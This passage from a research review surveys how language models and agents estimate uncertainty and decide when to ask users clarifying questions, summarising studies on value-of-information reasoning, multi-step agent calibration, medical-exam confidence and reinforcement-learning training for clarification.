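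Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. To test only the decision of when to ask, they had GPT-3.5 write the clarifying questions after showing it the possible interpretations. On ambiguous questions, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%.

They then limited how often the system could ask for clarification. The table shows the share of the full benefit of clarification that each method achieved, averaged over six combinations of model and task. If the system chose requests at random, asking about 10% of them would achieve 10% of the benefit on average.

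| How the system chooses when to ask | Asks about 10% | Asks about 20% | Asks about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Low probability of its answer | 7% | 16% | 22% |
| Semantic entropy of its answers | 13% | 21% | 32% |
| Entropy of simulated replies | 14% | 22% | 31% |

Simulating replies was only slightly better than choosing at random. Zhang and Choi's abstract reports twice the gain of random selection at the 10% limit, but this holds in only one of the six combinations. Answer probability did worse than random selection on average, perhaps because it also picks out questions that the model could not answer even if they were clear.

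A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. Asking hotel guests whether they are travelling for work tells a booking system more about them, but it may not change which hotels the system suggests. *Value of Information* (2026) therefore scores each question by how much the reply should improve the final action:

value of a question = expected result of acting after the reply − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

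The system stops asking when no question has a positive value.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a system called REVOIR. Like a belief tracker, REVOIR keeps a belief about what the user wants, but without a fixed list of values. A language model writes several possible intentions in ordinary language and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's replies to possible questions and estimates how well it could act after each reply.

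On household tasks where users had personal preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a system that always asked. REVOIR needed no training, only examples in its prompt.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who can correct the system after it acts. If the penalty for a wrong booking falls from 4 to 1.5 because the user can correct it, the threshold for asking in the earlier example rises from 25% to 67%. With REVOIR, asking was often no better than acting and waiting for a correction. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt to the possibility of correction, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

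These results suggest that a language model can use uncertainty well without a trained policy if it explicitly compares the consequences of its actions. However, REVOIR relies on language models to propose the intentions, weight them and score the outcomes, so overconfidence at any stage could lead to the wrong decision.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent that uses tools or websites makes a series of decisions, so small chances of error add up. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and the agent cannot recover from mistakes, its chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. High confidence in the next click is therefore weak evidence that the agent will complete the task.

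In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state their confidence in the next action at every step and rate how unclear the user's request was from 0 to 1. If the unclearness rating was 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev compared this with two simpler methods in which agents stated only their confidence in the action.

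He tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on a simulated shopping site and in a text-based household. In half the tasks, he removed a detail such as a product's colour or the object to move. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the complete request.

The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of tasks the agent asked about that were actually unclear) and recall (the share of unclear tasks that it asked about). The figures are averages over the five models.

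| What the agent states | Shopping, F1 | Shopping, tasks completed | Household, F1 | Household, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the action | 0.18 | 10.0% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| The same, with earlier statements kept in its history | 0.21 | 7.9% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Confidence in the action and uncertainty about the request, both kept in its history | 0.46 | 10.3% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

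Separating the two kinds of uncertainty made the agents much better at recognising unclear requests, but they did not complete noticeably more tasks. An agent that always asked for clarification would have an F1 of 0.67, because half the tasks were unclear. The new method barely beat that score in the household and fell below it on the shopping site, where the agents were right about whether to ask only 49% of the time.

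Across the study's five benchmarks, task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the new one. Matsnev suggests that agents can do only a limited amount of reasoning, and that judging the request leaves less for the task. But with roughly 2,500 attempts per method, a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every benchmark, and its ECE ranged from 24% to 66%. Matsnev also cites a survey by Oh and colleagues, which found that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the record of earlier steps grows.

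Combining the confidence from many steps into one score creates another problem, because the score can depend on the number of steps. On the original household tasks, a score based on the product of GPT-5.1's confidence at each step separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. When Matsnev replaced the confidence values with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed tasks took longer, so the high AUROC is not evidence that the agent knew when it was going wrong.

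### Confidence when the right answer is missing

A system that acts on its confidence should become less confident when it has too little information. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model with the relevant medical knowledge should have rejected the other three options.

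| Model | Stated confidence, original questions | Stated confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 90.8% | 97.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

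Average confidence fell for the three GPT models, but by far less than it should have, and it rose for the other two. GPT-5 seldom chose to abstain, but it made the fewest errors with confidence above 80%. Withholding its answers below that level would have stopped about three-quarters of its errors, but also many correct answers to the original questions, because its average confidence on those questions was only 81%.

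Llama 3's token probabilities gave a better warning than its stated confidence. The probability of the letter it chose averaged 28%, close to the 25% expected if it had no preference among four options. For GPT-4o, the average was 88%, so this check would not have helped.

The experiment removed the correct answer but left the description of the patient complete, so a doctor who noticed that the right drug was missing might still hesitate to choose "insufficient information". "None of the above" would have been a clearer option. Deleting a decisive symptom or test result would better test whether models ask for more information when it is needed.

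In a second experiment, the researchers left the questions intact but added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers interpret the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model would have had no reason to become less confident when its accuracy was almost the same. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse.

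### When asking changes the kind of uncertainty

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position* that the distinction between data and knowledge uncertainty no longer holds when a system can ask for more information.

Whether uncertainty in a conversation is reducible can depend on what the system plans to do next. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. No model could be sure from those words alone which release date the user wants, so the uncertainty is in the data. The system can reduce it, like a gap in knowledge, by asking which country the user means, but if it decides not to ask, the uncertainty is irreducible.

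As a practical objection, they also cite a 2024 finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a range of methods. If the two estimates rise and fall together, a system cannot use them to decide whether to ask the user or search a database.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose directly studying uncertainty about the user's request, along with how systems should ask questions and explain any remaining uncertainty. Ambiguous requests are common, and they cite research that found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. In another study they cite, the best model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with only 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

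One answer is that the division has always depended on the information available, as Liang and colleagues point out, drawing on earlier work by Hüllermeier and Waegeman. A user's reply adds information, just as the location did in the example of predicting house sales. The division can still be well defined at each turn, even though it may change after the next reply.

In the POMDP dialogue systems of the early 2010s, a belief tracker's uncertainty about which area the user wanted a hotel in could come from the user's words or the speech recogniser, and another question could reduce it in either case. The policy had to learn whether asking led to better results than searching immediately, which did not require classifying the uncertainty as data or knowledge uncertainty.

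Kirchhof and colleagues are therefore right that the labels do not determine what a system should do. The estimates are still useful, because a policy can learn what tends to happen when each one is high. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the division remains useful in training, for example when choosing which new examples to label. For conversations, it is more useful to divide uncertainty by whether the user, a search or neither could reduce it.

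### Training language models to use their uncertainty

The 2021 dialogue system's policy learned how to respond to uncertainty through reinforcement learning. Several recent projects train language models in a similar way. Matsnev describes SAGE-Agent, in which Suri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward weighted by certainty. The model's accuracy in deciding whether to ask for clarification rose from 36.5% to 65.2%. It is much larger than a belief tracker but small by current standards.

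*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles airline and retail requests. The reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the user's real goal:

reward ≈ log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

If a reply raises the probability of the right goal from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.59. If the goal was already clear and the question only adds a distraction, the reward can be negative, so it is better not to ask. Over the first 200 training steps, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15. The model therefore learned to ask more informative questions, but the reward does not measure how many more requests the agent completed as a result.

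*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards questions for the information they add, and trains models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to ask up to three questions per conversation. *CLAIM* (2026) first trains a model on examples selected using both entropy and another language model's judgement of whether a request is ambiguous. Using either signal alone gave worse results. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's decisions about when to ask, particularly on requests with high semantic uncertainty.

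These projects resemble the small dialogue systems more closely than do methods that only ask a model to state its confidence. They also need a substitute for marked answers, because assigning each reward requires knowing the user's goal. Researchers can choose that goal beforehand in a simulation, but a company's records of real conversations may not contain it.

Simulated users also make clarification look easier than it is. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, GPT-4o played the user and knew the goal exactly. A language model also played the user in the REVOIR experiments. Real people may not know the missing detail, or may give up after too many questions. In the 2021 study, every dialogue system succeeded less often with people than with the simulated user.
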